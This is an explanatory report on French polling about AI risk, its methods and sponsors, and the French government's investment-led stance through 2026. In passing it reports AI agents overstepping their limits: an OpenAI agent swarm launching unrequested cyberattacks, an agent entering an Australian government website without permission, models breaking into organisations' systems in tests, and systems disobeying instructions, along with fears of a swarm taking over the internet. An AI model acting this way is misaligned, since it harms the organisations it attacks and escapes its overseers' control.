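# French public opinion on AI risk and the position of France's governing elite

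## Who asks the French about AI, and what the polls can show

French pollsters have regularly asked the public about artificial intelligence (AI) since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Most respondents are uneasy about the technology, and in September 2026 a majority saw at least a moderate risk that it could destroy humanity. Over the same period, French governments have focused on investment, adoption and competitiveness, and have treated catastrophe as secondary. Do the public's worries differ from the government's position, or does the contrast come partly from the way pollsters ask? If the two do differ, why has that mattered so little in French politics?

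*Existential risk* is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a comparable, permanent catastrophe. One route to it is *loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Both are much narrower than "worry about AI", which may be a respondent's worry about a job, a child's homework or a faked video. The *governing elite* here means the president, ministers, senior officials, official advisers and the business leaders close to them, who do not all agree with one another.

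An *opinion-policy gap* exists when most people say they want one thing and the government does something else. Finding one requires asking people what they want done and comparing their answers with what the government did. Asking only whether they worry about AI isn't enough, because someone can fear AI and still want France to build more of it to avoid depending on American or Chinese firms.

*Salience* is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, whatever their opinion on it. A government can ignore a large majority with little political risk if hardly anyone in that majority bases their vote on the issue.

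### The pollsters and their clients

Six commercial firms come up often. Ifop, the oldest, dates from 1938. Ipsos bva is the French business of the multinational Ipsos, which absorbed its rival BVA. OpinionWay became known for internet polling, and Elabe is best known for its polls for news broadcasters. Toluna Harris Interactive belongs to Toluna, which runs online panels. The political scientist Jean-Yves Dormagen started Cluster17, the newest of the six, which sorts respondents into sixteen groups by their values as well as by the usual age and occupation.

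Pollsters ask the French about AI because clients pay them to. The clients are technology firms, consultancies, campaign groups that want AI slowed or regulated, regional councils, newspapers and think tanks. A company that sells AI services mostly wants to know who uses the tools and what holds the others back. A campaign group is more likely to ask about extinction, because no other clients will pay for that question. As a result, there are many French polls on AI use and general attitudes but fewer on existential risk, and those depend more on clients who already have a view.

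A poll's name also does not always show who commissioned it. The title of Ipsos bva's monthly political barometer includes the Sunday newspaper *La Tribune Dimanche* and CESI, an engineering school, but in the technical notice for July 2026, Ipsos bva (2026) listed only the newspaper as the client.

### How an online quota sample works

That notice shows the standard French method. French law requires pollsters to file one with the Commission des sondages, the polling regulator, whenever a published poll bears on electoral debate. A poll purely about AI can fall outside the rule, and readers then depend on whatever the pollster chooses to publish.

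Ipsos bva invited members of its own panel, people who have signed up to answer questionnaires online, and interviewed 1,001 adults between 15 and 17 July. Each earned points worth less than one euro. Rather than drawing names at random, the firm used a *quota sample*, filled to match the French adult population on sex, age, occupation, region and size of town. Once the pollster has enough retired women from small towns, for example, it stops accepting them.

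Quotas never fill perfectly, so the pollster weights the answers. If manual workers should make up 12% of the sample but make up only 10%, each one counts as 1.2 people. Ipsos bva weighted on the same demographic traits and on how people remembered voting in the 2022 presidential election and the 2024 European election. Weighting on past votes makes sense for a poll about presidential candidates, but it helps a poll about AI only to the extent that attitudes to AI follow party lines.

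For a random sample of $n$ people in which a share $p$ gives some answer, the usual 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 1,001 people and a result of 50%, that is 3.1 points either way. With 500 people it is 4.4 points, and with 100, which may be all the supporters of a small party in a poll, it is 9.8. If two polls each have a margin of 3.1 points, the margin on the difference between them is about 4.4, so a rise from 50% to 53% may be only sampling error.

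The margin-of-error calculation assumes random selection, which quota samples don't use. Ipsos bva says that only random polls justify the calculation and that nobody can determine the margin for a quota poll. The firm adds that pollsters consider it close to that of a random poll, but this is a working convention. The formula describes error due to chance in selecting respondents, while the bigger danger in an online panel is that the pool of volunteers doesn't represent the population.

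As an invented example, suppose that 60% of French adults are worried about AI, and that worried people are one third less likely than others to join an online panel, whatever their age, job or region. A pollster could fill every quota correctly and still find that only 50% are worried. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 would shrink the published margin of error from about three points to one, but the result would still be ten points too low. The error could also run the other way. Online panels exclude people who are not online, and their members are comfortable enough with digital tools to fill in questionnaires for small payments. This might distort a poll about AI, though it would hardly matter for one about the price of petrol.

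The polls are still useful despite these limits. A quota poll that finds 75% against 20% shows a majority unless its bias is enormous. Trends are more reliable than the percentages themselves if the same firm asks the same question of the same kind of panel, because a constant bias mostly cancels out. A 52% result on a question asked once is much less reliable, as is a four-point gap between two firms.

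### What a client can do with the questions

A client does not need to falsify anything to get a congenial result. The choice of questions is usually enough.

A *forced-choice question* makes people pick between two stated options, such as whether AI is a threat or an opportunity. Plenty of people think it is both, but they have to pick one, so the published figure makes the country look split into two camps. If the same people are given a third option ("as much one as the other"), the camps may shrink a good deal.

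Results from questions that use a scale also depend on how the answers are grouped afterwards. If the options are "no risk", "low", "moderate", "high" and "very high", combining the top two can give a minority, while adding "moderate" can give a majority. Both figures are accurate, but they measure different things, and headlines rarely specify which answers were combined.

Wording affects answers most when the question is about policy. A halt sounds like ordinary prudence if people are asked whether companies should stop until their systems are proved safe, but like surrender if they are asked whether France should stop while the United States and China carry on. Most people have never thought about either question, so they rely on the wording to answer it. Earlier questions also have an effect, and ten about cyberattacks and lost jobs will influence how people answer an eleventh about regulation.

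In its July 2026 barometer, Ipsos bva asked respondents to choose, from a list of twelve issues, the three that worried them most personally. The list included purchasing power, crime, the environment, public debt and epidemics, but not AI. This omission shows that AI was not yet on a standard list of French political worries. But because respondents could not choose it, its absence from the results is not evidence that the French rank it low.

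Readers can check for a sponsor's influence by reading the full questionnaire and seeing whether polls for clients with opposite interests get similar answers. When a firm that sells AI reports that its customers are frightened, the finding is more credible because it runs against the firm's interests. A campaign group's poll may also be sound, but if the results support its cause, the wording needs a closer look before anyone relies on them.

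### The missing survey of the elite

There are many polls of the French public on AI but almost none of the governing elite. No published survey appears to have asked French members of parliament, senior officials or company heads how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, or whether they would accept slower development to avoid one. Evidence of their position has to come from speeches, official reports, budgets, votes, and what French negotiators ask for in Brussels.

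Public and elite opinion are hard to compare because a poll respondent answers in private, without consequences, about something they will probably never decide, whereas a minister speaks in public to voters, investors and foreign governments, and may be much more worried than the speech suggests. Decisions are better evidence than speeches because they commit money or political support, but a decision to fund data centres still doesn't show what the person who signed it believes about extinction. It is therefore safer to describe the elite's position than its beliefs. This kind of evidence can't support the claim that French leaders "do not believe" in existential risk, unless the claim is about a named person who has said so.

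### The calls for a slowdown, July to November 2026

French adults polled about AI in late September 2026 may well have just heard the head of a leading AI company say that the industry was going too fast. Anyone comparing their answers with earlier ones needs to know what happened in between.

In July, employees of the companies that build *frontier models*, the most capable AI models, published an open statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026) reported on 28 July, in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, that more than 1,100 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed it; the count later reached 1,171. The signatories argued that their companies might be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They wrote that no company or country wants to slow down alone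 and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They did not ask anyone to stop, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

One signatory was Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic. On 12 September he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling for slower progress in what AI models can do. He said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He also cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

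His plan had three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic immediately committed to doing so. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where laws hinder such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

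This falls short of a *pause*, a temporary halt to developing the most powerful models. "Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress," Amodei wrote. He added that calls to pause or slow AI had made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the danger from such weak models. His position was still a reversal of the one he held in January, when he called AI an existential risk but judged a slowdown basically impossible because autocracies would press on, as Puel (2026) recalled in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*. That article appeared in the magazine *Le Grand Continent*, which published a French translation of Amodei's text the same day. Puel also considered the measures Anthropic took on alone to be modest.

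French headlines used *ralentir* (to slow down) where the English had "pace" (to regulate speed). Hermann (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI et Elon Musk veulent ralentir sur l'IA*, translated Amodei's title that way too. The translation is fair enough, since Amodei does ask for a slowdown in the text. But a respondent who has read *ralentir* may well think a pollster's question about a *pause* refers to the same proposal.

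Two rivals backed Amodei within hours. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote on X, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and said the subject had been a main topic of discussion at the company for weeks (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow*). Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, also supported Amodei (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied on 15 September that competition already gives laboratories a reason to build safely. Hermann, writing for the French technology site *Next*, suspected that economic and geopolitical interests were also behind the talk of safety.

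President Donald Trump rejected calls for an AI slowdown on 13 September. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports that he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen. He also did not want to give up the American lead over China, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). RTL reported his response to French audiences the next day in *Nous devançons la Chine* (2026), whose title comes from Trump's boast that the United States was ahead. His rejection mattered because both the employees' statement and Amodei's second step relied on help from the US government.

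By contrast, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament in her State of the Union speech on 16 September that the heads of the most advanced companies thought it was time to slow down on self-improving models, and that Europe should think so too. She promised a meeting with the laboratories but did not set a date or name any of them (Stanciuc, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, 2026). She also pledged closer cooperation on safety with Canada and the United Kingdom (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026).

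The written commitments were milder than the speech. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) promises to bring the main laboratories together and discuss how Europe can "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". It also lists new initiatives for industrial AI in health, transport, farming, manufacturing, and defence and space. The Commission would therefore support a slowdown run by the companies themselves while promoting more AI elsewhere in the economy. Even so, its head had gone on record in favour of slowing the most advanced models, four days after Amodei's essay and in the middle of the month in which a French majority acknowledged a risk to humanity.

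The argument continued into November, when Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed principles for legislation and described what Anthropic had done voluntarily to follow them.

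## The government's case for building AI faster

French ministers do not usually claim that AI is safe. Their case is that France will be poorer and more dependent, and no safer, if it leaves the technology to others. The speeches, plans and interviews of 2025 and 2026 add up to an argument with five steps:

1. Europe is behind the United States and China in models, chips and computing power.
2. Dependence on foreign models is dangerous in itself, because whoever controls a model can change it, raise its price or cut off access.
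3. Companies that make little use of AI lose productivity, and the whole economy grows more slowly.
4. AI is already hurting people, especially children, and governments should deal with that before turning to disasters that may never happen.
5. Countries without an AI industry have little say over the rules that govern it.

If all five hold, the sensible response to a warning about catastrophe is to build more AI in France and negotiate limits on it from a stronger position.

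Even people who want much tighter control accept that Europe is behind. One of them, Barichella (2026), reports in *Révolution des technologies de l’intelligence artificielle à l’horizon 2035* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control 65% of the European cloud, that Nvidia supplies nearly all the processors, and that about 20% of European companies have adopted AI, compared with 43% in the United States. He adds that the American Cloud Act, which covers data that American providers hold abroad, cancels out the protections of European privacy law.

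The AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said on the radio on 15 June 2026 that the suspension of Anthropic's models would help Europe "reduce its technological dependencies", according to RTL's *L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West* (2026). A hospital or ministry that relies on an American model has little recourse if the supplier withdraws it, and one such scare may be enough to make it look for a supplier closer to home. Le Hénanff also said that Europe had a framework for keeping AI under control and cared about both "innovation and protection".

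Business leaders make the argument about rules and influence most bluntly. In October 2026, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, warned that Europe would get "leftovers" if it gave up on frontier models, and the head of the German translation company DeepL said "We need our own models" (both reported in Constantin (2026), *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). Their argument is the weakest of the five steps. The AI Act already binds American companies that sell in Europe, and its force comes from the size of the European market, which does not depend on having a leading European AI company. A domestic industry would help more with things laws cannot secure, such as access to the best models in a crisis, or engineers who understand them well enough to inspect them.

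The argument for focusing on present harms is partly about evidence. Officials have limited time, and they can document what a chatbot did to a teenager but not an extinction that hasn't happened. But if a catastrophe would be irreversible, waiting for proof would mean preparing too late. The two concerns also compete less than ministers imply, since an authority that tests models before release could look for both kinds of danger.

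### The Paris summit, Mistral and the adoption drive

Macron had treated AI as an industrial race since March 2018, when he promised in a speech at the Collège de France to spend €1.5 billion of public money on it by 2022. In March 2024 the government's AI Commission, led by the economist Philippe Aghion and the telecoms executive Anne Bouverot, asked for about €5 billion a year for five years.

Much larger sums came with the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. Britain had started the series at Bletchley Park in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit, but France named its own the AI Action Summit, and investment took much of the attention. On television the evening before the summit, Macron announced €109 billion of planned investment in AI in France. He said this was equivalent, for a country of France's size, to Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre project, which is about right by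 population.

Most of the money was private, and much of it foreign. Investors from the United Arab Emirates offered €30 to €50 billion for a giant data-centre campus, and the Canadian fund manager Brookfield offered €20 billion. These were intentions spread over several years, so the €109 billion reflects the government's ambitions more than actual spending. The state mostly contributed land, permits and electricity. Macron promised data centres fast-tracked procedures like those used to rebuild Notre-Dame in five years, and advertised French nuclear power with the slogan "plug, baby, plug", a reply to Trump's "drill, baby, drill".

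About sixty countries, including China and India, signed the summit's closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, and Britain complained that the text did too little on global governance and national security. Amodei said the summit had been a missed opportunity, though he did not call for a slowdown until the following year.

Mistral, founded in 2023, is the government's best evidence that France can still compete. The public investment bank Bpifrance has invested in it, and Cédric O, who was Macron's digital minister until 2022, advised it from the start. Before the summit, Macron told television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. These ties make Mensch one of the business leaders closest to the government, though he speaks for his company and not always for ministers.

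The other half of the policy is getting people to use AI. In July 2025 the government launched a €200 million plan called *Osez l'IA* ("Dare AI"). The government wants all large companies, 80% of small and medium-sized firms and half of the very smallest to use AI by 2030.

### Are French firms really behind?

The Banque de France, the central bank, published two sets of findings in 2026. In May, Mouabbi and Stumpner (2026), in *An AI Adoption Gap Among French Firms?*, used a European Central Bank survey from the last quarter of 2025, with 4,968 firms in twelve euro-area countries, 625 of them French. They counted the firms that reported "moderate or significant" use of AI:

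| | France | Euro area |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 23% | 39% |
| Large firms (over 250 employees) | 22% | 46% |
| Services | 31% | 40% |
| Trade | 18% | 30% |
| Industry | 21% | 28% |
| Construction | 17% | 28% |
| AI's share of investment planned for the next year | 7.2% | 9.1% |

Germany was at 46%, Spain at 44% and Italy at 27%. With 625 firms, the sampling error on the French figure would be a little over three points if the sample were random, so the sixteen-point gap with the euro area is real unless French managers describe the same habits more modestly than German ones. All the answers are self-reported, and managers in the two countries may understand "moderate" differently. But the lag appears in every sector and every size of firm, so France's mix of businesses does not explain it.

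Mouabbi and Stumpner found little else that does. French firms gave largely similar answers to others, though they were slightly less likely to blame a lack of skills and slightly more likely to mention data, privacy and ethics.

The government hopes France will catch up. Mouabbi and Stumpner see "little indication" of this and expect the gap to widen, because firms that already use AI heavily also plan to invest more in it, and French firms plan to invest less than average. That forecast is less certain than the existing gap. It rests partly on a 55% correlation between countries' past and planned AI investment, and with only twelve countries, chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about 6% of the time. Plans also tend to exceed actual spending. In the same survey, the average share of investment going to AI was 1.8% for the previous year's spending and 9.1% for the next year's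 plans.

By the autumn the central bank had a much bigger French survey, of some 7,000 firms with at least 20 employees, which it ran between February and April 2026. Genre and Parpais (2026) report in *AI is gaining ground in French firms* that 67% of them used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 23%. It counts any use, including experiments, and most of the 67% were experimenting or using the tools to a limited extent. It also excludes the smallest firms, as well as wholesale and retail trade. Genre and Parpais describe rapid diffusion within France, but other countries may be moving just as fast. The central bank expected to publish a comparison with Germany, Spain and Italy by the end of 2026.

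Of the French firms using generative AI, 31% said it had already raised their productivity, and 6% called the effect significant. Among firms using AI or planning to, 60% expected gains over the next three years. Genre and Parpais put the share reporting gains at 22% across all firms, users or not, while a separate survey of executives in the United States, Britain, Australia and Germany a few months earlier found a net 9%. Because the two surveys differ in timing and in the firms they covered, the comparison is at most weak evidence that France is doing better than its reputation, but it does count against the claim that low adoption is already slowing French growth.

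Ministers can also cite evidence on jobs. Mouabbi and Stumpner found that in manufacturing and services, the firms using AI most expected to hire more than other firms did, and they cite work by Aghion and colleagues that associates adoption with growing employment in French firms. They warn that these are correlations, since growing firms may simply be more likely to buy new tools. But among firms in the autumn study that were users or prospective users of AI, 21% expected it to reduce their workforce over the next three years, and far fewer expected an increase.

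Among firms that did not use AI, 49% said they had no use for it and 24% lacked the skills, while only 11% blamed regulation and 6% ethical concerns. Among firms that already used it, 27% named regulatory obstacles, mostly to do with data protection. This supports ministers who want simpler rules, although more of these firms mentioned missing skills. Of the firms using generative AI, 85% used it to produce text, mainly for office work. A company that could not find a use for the chatbots available in 2026 would lose very little if laboratories took longer to develop the next year's models.

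The growth argument therefore supports training people and helping small firms, but it is a poor reason to object to slower progress at the frontier. It is also in tension with the argument about dependence. Genre and Parpais say employees typically start using AI through tools like ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, and they note that some of the gains could go to companies outside Europe. If adoption rises before French or European suppliers can meet the demand, a successful *Osez l'IA* will make France more dependent on the American models that Le Hénanff wants to rely on less.

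### What changed after September 2026

On 25 September, Macron gave his first major response to that month's calls for a slowdown, at the Élysée with Pope Leo XIV beside him. He asked for an "international organisation" for AI. According to *IA* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story published by Noovo Info, he said leaders had a responsibility not to let the best models end up in a few hands "that would have to decide for all humanity", or to let exponential advances "lead us to lose control".

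That is the language of loss of control, from a president whose own summit had been mostly about investment. He proposed an institution as the remedy and, as reported, did not ask anyone to slow down. His two fears also call for conflicting responses. Having more companies build AI, including a strong Mistral, would help if the problem is that a few American companies own the best models. But if nobody can control the most capable systems, every additional company in the race makes it harder to reach an agreement and to check that everyone respects it. An international organisation could in principle spread access while limiting what anyone may build, but it would have to decide which goal to put first.

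Mistral's answer was firmer. On 29 September, Mensch told CNBC that the US safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors", and the channel reported that Mistral had no plans to slow the development of its advanced models (Constantin, *A cover for the negligence*, 2026). In June he had already accused American rivals of a "marketing of fear" and argued that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation to stop competitors from catching up (franceinfo, *Solidifier des monopoles*, 2026).

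The French technology press gave his suspicion some support. Imperatrice (2026), in *Anthropic appelle à ralentir la course à l’IA*, pointed out that a week after Amodei's appeal his company was reportedly considering a new model to answer OpenAI's latest. Loupia (2026), in *Les patrons de l’IA veulent ralentir la course*, complained that neither Amodei nor Altman nor Musk had explained how a slowdown would work, although Amodei's essay did set out three steps. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, made the same argument as Mensch and told technology companies to stop pretending that their motives were "purely altruistic".

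Still, Mensch's explanation had shifted between June and September from fear as marketing, which implies that there is little to be afraid of, to negligence, which implies that something really went wrong. By late September, OpenAI had just cancelled a model that failed the company's safety standards, one of its agents had got into an Australian government website without permission, and Anthropic had described three tests in which its models broke into real organisations' systems. Mensch told CNBC that agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect", and that companies need systems to contain them. Mistral supplies its customers with monitoring for their agents, so he regards loss of control as an engineering problem that a careful company can solve, while Amodei thinks that careful companies will also need more time.

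Mensch also said that the American lead was "not extremely large" and that Mistral's next model would close the gap "very significantly". He was raising money for computing power, which gave him a reason to sound optimistic, but if taken at face value, his claim weakens the case for hurrying. A slowdown limited to the leaders would help a company trying to catch them, so his objection makes sense only if he expects the rules to bind followers as well, or to be so expensive to obey that only the leaders can afford them. That worry is reasonable, and rules that apply only above a high level of capability would largely address it. They would not help if Mistral reached that level, which is its stated ambition.

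In October the foreign minister also took up the subject, with reflections on an unprecedented series of AI events at the UN Security Council, which *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) presented to French readers. On 9 November, as part of the Paris Peace Forum, Macron held a working session on AI safety by videoconference with about fifty participants. That evening his office published the *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (Élysée, 2026), a "Paris Call" for AI safety and security.

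Safety was now in the title, as it had not been in February 2025, but the opening lines are closer to the older policy. They describe the adoption of reliable AI as an unprecedented engine of economic, scientific and social progress, and give the aim as laying the foundations for "safe adoption". The text also notes that frontier models cross national borders, which is the usual premise for international rules. The wording could come from a government that takes the danger more seriously than before, or from one that has learned to present adoption as a safety policy.

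Macron was much more specific about children. He called for a ban on AI that puts them at risk, Journal du Net reported on 10 November (*Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants*, 2026). The same day, the presidency announced that it had received an expert report on generative AI and vulnerabilities (Élysée, *Remise du rapport de la Commission d’experts « IA générative et vulnérabilités »*, 2026). Participants at the Peace Forum committed to having AI tools for children tested and evaluated beforehand (Élysée, *9ème édition du Forum de Paris sur la Paix*, 2026). Frontier models received only a declaration. Present harms therefore still took priority over frontier models, as they had in the summer, though Macron now spoke about both.

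### How far the elite agrees

Barichella's study is the clearest sign of disagreement in circles close to power. He wrote it for the Institut Jacques Delors, a pro-European think tank named after the former president of the European Commission, and published it in June 2026, three months before Amodei's appeal. In the subtitle, he calls for limits that keep humans in control. The study was commissioned by CRiP, a French club of managers who run companies' computer systems and would have to switch off an AI agent that went wrong.

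He writes that the technology sector has put ease of use and performance first, sometimes at the expense of human control, and that engineers working on the next generation of AI have reported systems disobeying instructions. He wants "kill switches" that shut a system down at once, a fast way to report problems to developers, and effective human supervision throughout a model's life. Several of his other proposals would slow the drive to adopt AI. Companies with more than 50 employees would need an ethics committee to audit their use of AI every year. Collective agreements would restrict AI to extra work or low-value tasks, and from 2028 a "robot tax" could make firms pay for the employees they replace.

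None of this amounts to a pause on frontier models, and he agrees with the government that Europe is weak. He asks for at least €100 billion by 2030 to protect the parts of the economy that AI disrupts, half of it for training, and at least €300 billion by 2035 to reduce dependence on foreign technology. He disagrees with ministers about what has to come first and whether simpler European rules are worth losing the protections they may remove.

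Barichella also collected 460 questionnaires. Of these, 423 came from the institute's network of researchers, European officials, think tanks, NGOs and public administrations, and 37 came from CRiP members. These people are closer to the governing elite than the respondents to an ordinary poll. But they were recruited through two mailing lists and chose to reply, so their answers can't replace the missing survey of the elite.

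Macron's September speech drew more agreement outside government than his domestic policies usually do. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the presidential candidate of the left-wing party La France insoumise, wrote that Macron had "made the right choice" in supporting a world authority. Olivier Faure, the Socialist leader, proposed a yearly meeting of leaders and experts modelled on the climate conferences. He also wanted a national authority, like the one for medicines, to test all AI systems before they go on sale. In November Macron accepted that principle, but only for children's tools.

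## The case that a worried majority is being ignored

Some French campaigners argue that hardly anyone in France asked for the faster AI development their government is pursuing. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), an AI safety group founded in Paris in 2024, makes this case most fully. It wants binding international limits on the most dangerous kinds of AI and closer checks on the companies that build them. Pause IA, the French branch of the international PauseAI movement, campaigns for a pause in AI development. Both groups see a clear gap between what the public wants and what the government is doing.

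The dispute goes back at least to 2024, when 14 experts and five organisations published a critique of the AI Commission's report. The Commission had called existential risks hypothetical, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American foreign-policy think tank, noted that July. The Commission did warn that the country might "risk losing control of our future", in the words of the French government's English edition, but it meant falling behind the United States and China.

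Carnegie, which had no part in the French campaign, also thought the Commission's position would be hard to maintain. It wrote that France had to contend with public and expert opinion, "both of which point to caution". Some polling already supported the claim about public opinion. Before the Bletchley summit, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, had commissioned a survey in nine countries, including France. Its *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* found widespread support for testing AI for safety, although such support does not show how fast people want AI to develop.

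### What OpinionWay found

CeSIA paid OpinionWay to ask about that. It published the results a few weeks before the G7's digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026, and put the most striking number in the headline, *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* ("Only 8% of French people want to accelerate AI").

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Pace of AI development | 8% want to speed it up in France and Europe; 42% want to slow it sharply or pause it temporarily |
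| What should guide AI above all | 62% safety, rights and ethics; 21% performance and innovation |
| AI helping to design chemical or biological weapons | 78% worried |
| Losing control of certain AI systems | 75% worried |
| International agreements to ban uses and capabilities that threaten human life or fundamental rights | Nearly 80% in favour |

Large majorities also backed compulsory independent audits and incident reporting, and heavier legal liability for AI providers, though CeSIA gives no percentages for these.

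CeSIA's article does not give the sample size, the interview dates or the exact wording of the questions, so the descriptions in the table are the sponsor's. The sample was probably similar in size to the quota sample of 1,071 adults that OpinionWay used for another poll, Kelio's *L’intelligence artificielle et les ressources humaines en entreprise*, published in March 2026. With about 1,000 people, and treating the sample as random, the margin of error would be about three points on the 42% and under two on the 8%. Chance could not produce a gap that wide, but leading questions could, and nobody can rule them out without seeing the questionnaire.

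### Does it matter that a safety group paid?

CeSIA had a strong interest in the poll's results. Its director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, lists influencing the G7 among the aims of its seven-person team. He also started the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for international bans that 12 Nobel laureates have endorsed (Segerie, 2026). Red lines were one of the measures in the poll, so CeSIA was testing the popularity of its own main proposal shortly before a G7 meeting.

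Polls for other clients suggest that CeSIA did not create the unease. In September 2026, a survey for the news outlet POLITICO found that 48.3% of the French favoured suspending development of the most powerful models, according to Levy (2026) in *IA avancée*. It also found that 62.3% saw at least a moderate risk of extinction, which Loupia (2026) reported to French readers in *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*. POLITICO's respondents answered after Amodei's appeal and about a narrower group of models, so the difference between this 48.3% and CeSIA's 42% does not show a trend. But if CeSIA's wording had badly inflated its figure, a poll with no safety group behind it should probably have found less support for stopping.

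The sponsor's influence is easier to see in the choice of subjects. A year earlier, Toluna Harris Interactive had polled 1,025 people for Google. *Les enjeux du numérique et du développement de l’Intelligence Artificielle* (Gérard, Reich and Riedler, 2025) reports that the French regard AI as indispensable to competitiveness, though not as a priority. This does not contradict CeSIA's results. Google's poll dealt with the economy and CeSIA's mostly with danger, and each client got a finding it could use.

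### The half that chose neither extreme

The 8% and the 42% together make up only half the sample, and CeSIA does not report what the rest said. They may have wanted AI to continue at its present pace or slow down a little, or they may have had no opinion. The word "sharply" may mean that a milder slowdown was also an option.

CeSIA's published figures don't show whether a majority of the French want AI to go slower. If everyone in the missing half chose a mild slowdown, 92% would want that. If they all chose the present pace, only 42% would, and 58% would be content with the current pace or a faster one. A client with the opposite interest could have used the same poll to report, accurately, that most French people do not ask for a sharp slowdown or a pause.

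The question offers even less support for Pause IA's central demand, because the 42% combines people who want a pause with people who want only a sharp slowdown, and the size of each group is unknown. As CeSIA describes it, the question was also about AI in general, so some of these respondents may have been thinking of faked videos or chatbots in schools and may have no view on frontier models.

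The poll does show that few people want the acceleration Macron promised. He told the Paris summit in February 2025 that "Europe will accelerate, France will accelerate", a line CeSIA quotes against him. Fifteen months later, only 8% of people wanted to speed up, and those who wanted to slow down sharply or stop outnumbered them by five to one. Even a poorly worded question would be unlikely to produce so low a figure if the public were enthusiastic about acceleration.

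### Protection at no cost

The nearly 80% support for international bans is much weaker evidence, though it is the larger number. CeSIA's question concerned AI that threatens human life or fundamental rights, and it is hard to see why anyone would want to allow that. A real ban would have drawbacks, since France might have to give up a useful system, let foreign inspectors into its data centres, or watch another country cheat. As far as CeSIA's account shows, respondents did not have to weigh these drawbacks.

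Ipsos' *Vivre avec l’intelligence artificielle* (2024) surveyed 1,000 people under 66 in each of 11 countries, and nearly nine in ten favoured regulating AI by law. People almost always agree to protection when they have to give up nothing for it. A minister can conclude from this result that rules are popular, but not which rules, or what people would give up for them.

An Elabe poll of 1,503 people, conducted for the Hauts-de-France region in northern France on 1 and 2 June 2026, came closer to asking whether people would accept slower innovation in exchange for safety. Xinhua's *Près de deux Français sur trois utilisent des outils d'IA (Sondage)* (2026) reports that 46% preferred strong regulation even if it slowed innovation, while 43% preferred rules that kept a balance with innovation. With a sample that size, the three-point lead could easily be due to chance. Most respondents to the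 same poll called AI a threat, according to Boursorama's *L'IA est utilisée par deux Français sur trois* (2026). Many worried people therefore seem to hesitate over strong regulation when it might slow innovation.

However, a majority for AI safety does not always disappear when a poll question mentions a drawback. Gallup asked Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% said yes, while 9% preferred speed with fewer rules. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which exists to keep the United States competitive in technology and had no obvious reason to want that answer.

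The two countries may differ, but the polls also offered different answers. Gallup asked people to choose between safety and speed, while Elabe also offered a balance. CeSIA's 62% to 21% result comes from a two-way choice like Gallup's, and the safety side included "rights and ethics", which would also attract people concerned about privacy or discrimination. A middle option would probably shrink the 62%, but it might shrink the 21% as well. The French disagree about how strict the rules should be, but very few want no rules at all. At most 11% of Elabe's respondents rejected both kinds of regulation.

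### Support across party lines

CeSIA answers the charge that it is passing off a campaign as public opinion by saying that its results hold across the political spectrum. It writes that this is an anomaly in a country as polarised as France and deserves to be taken seriously. CeSIA does not publish figures for each party, but the overall results confirm part of the claim. Only 8% of respondents want to accelerate, so even if they all supported the same party, they would be a majority of its supporters only if that party made up less than 16% of the sample. In a party that made up a fifth of the sample, they would be at most 40%.

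The same arithmetic cannot confirm the claim about regulation. Slightly more than a fifth of respondents did not back international bans, and in theory they could all belong to one large party. That is unlikely, and CeSIA says the support was broad, but readers cannot verify this. Support within small groups would also be hard to measure. In Cluster17's *Le regard des Français sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), which had 1,543 respondents, a values group with 6% or 7% of the population would include roughly 100 people. Support near 80% would still be a clear majority in a group that size, but if support were close to half, the poll could not show whether most of the group agreed.

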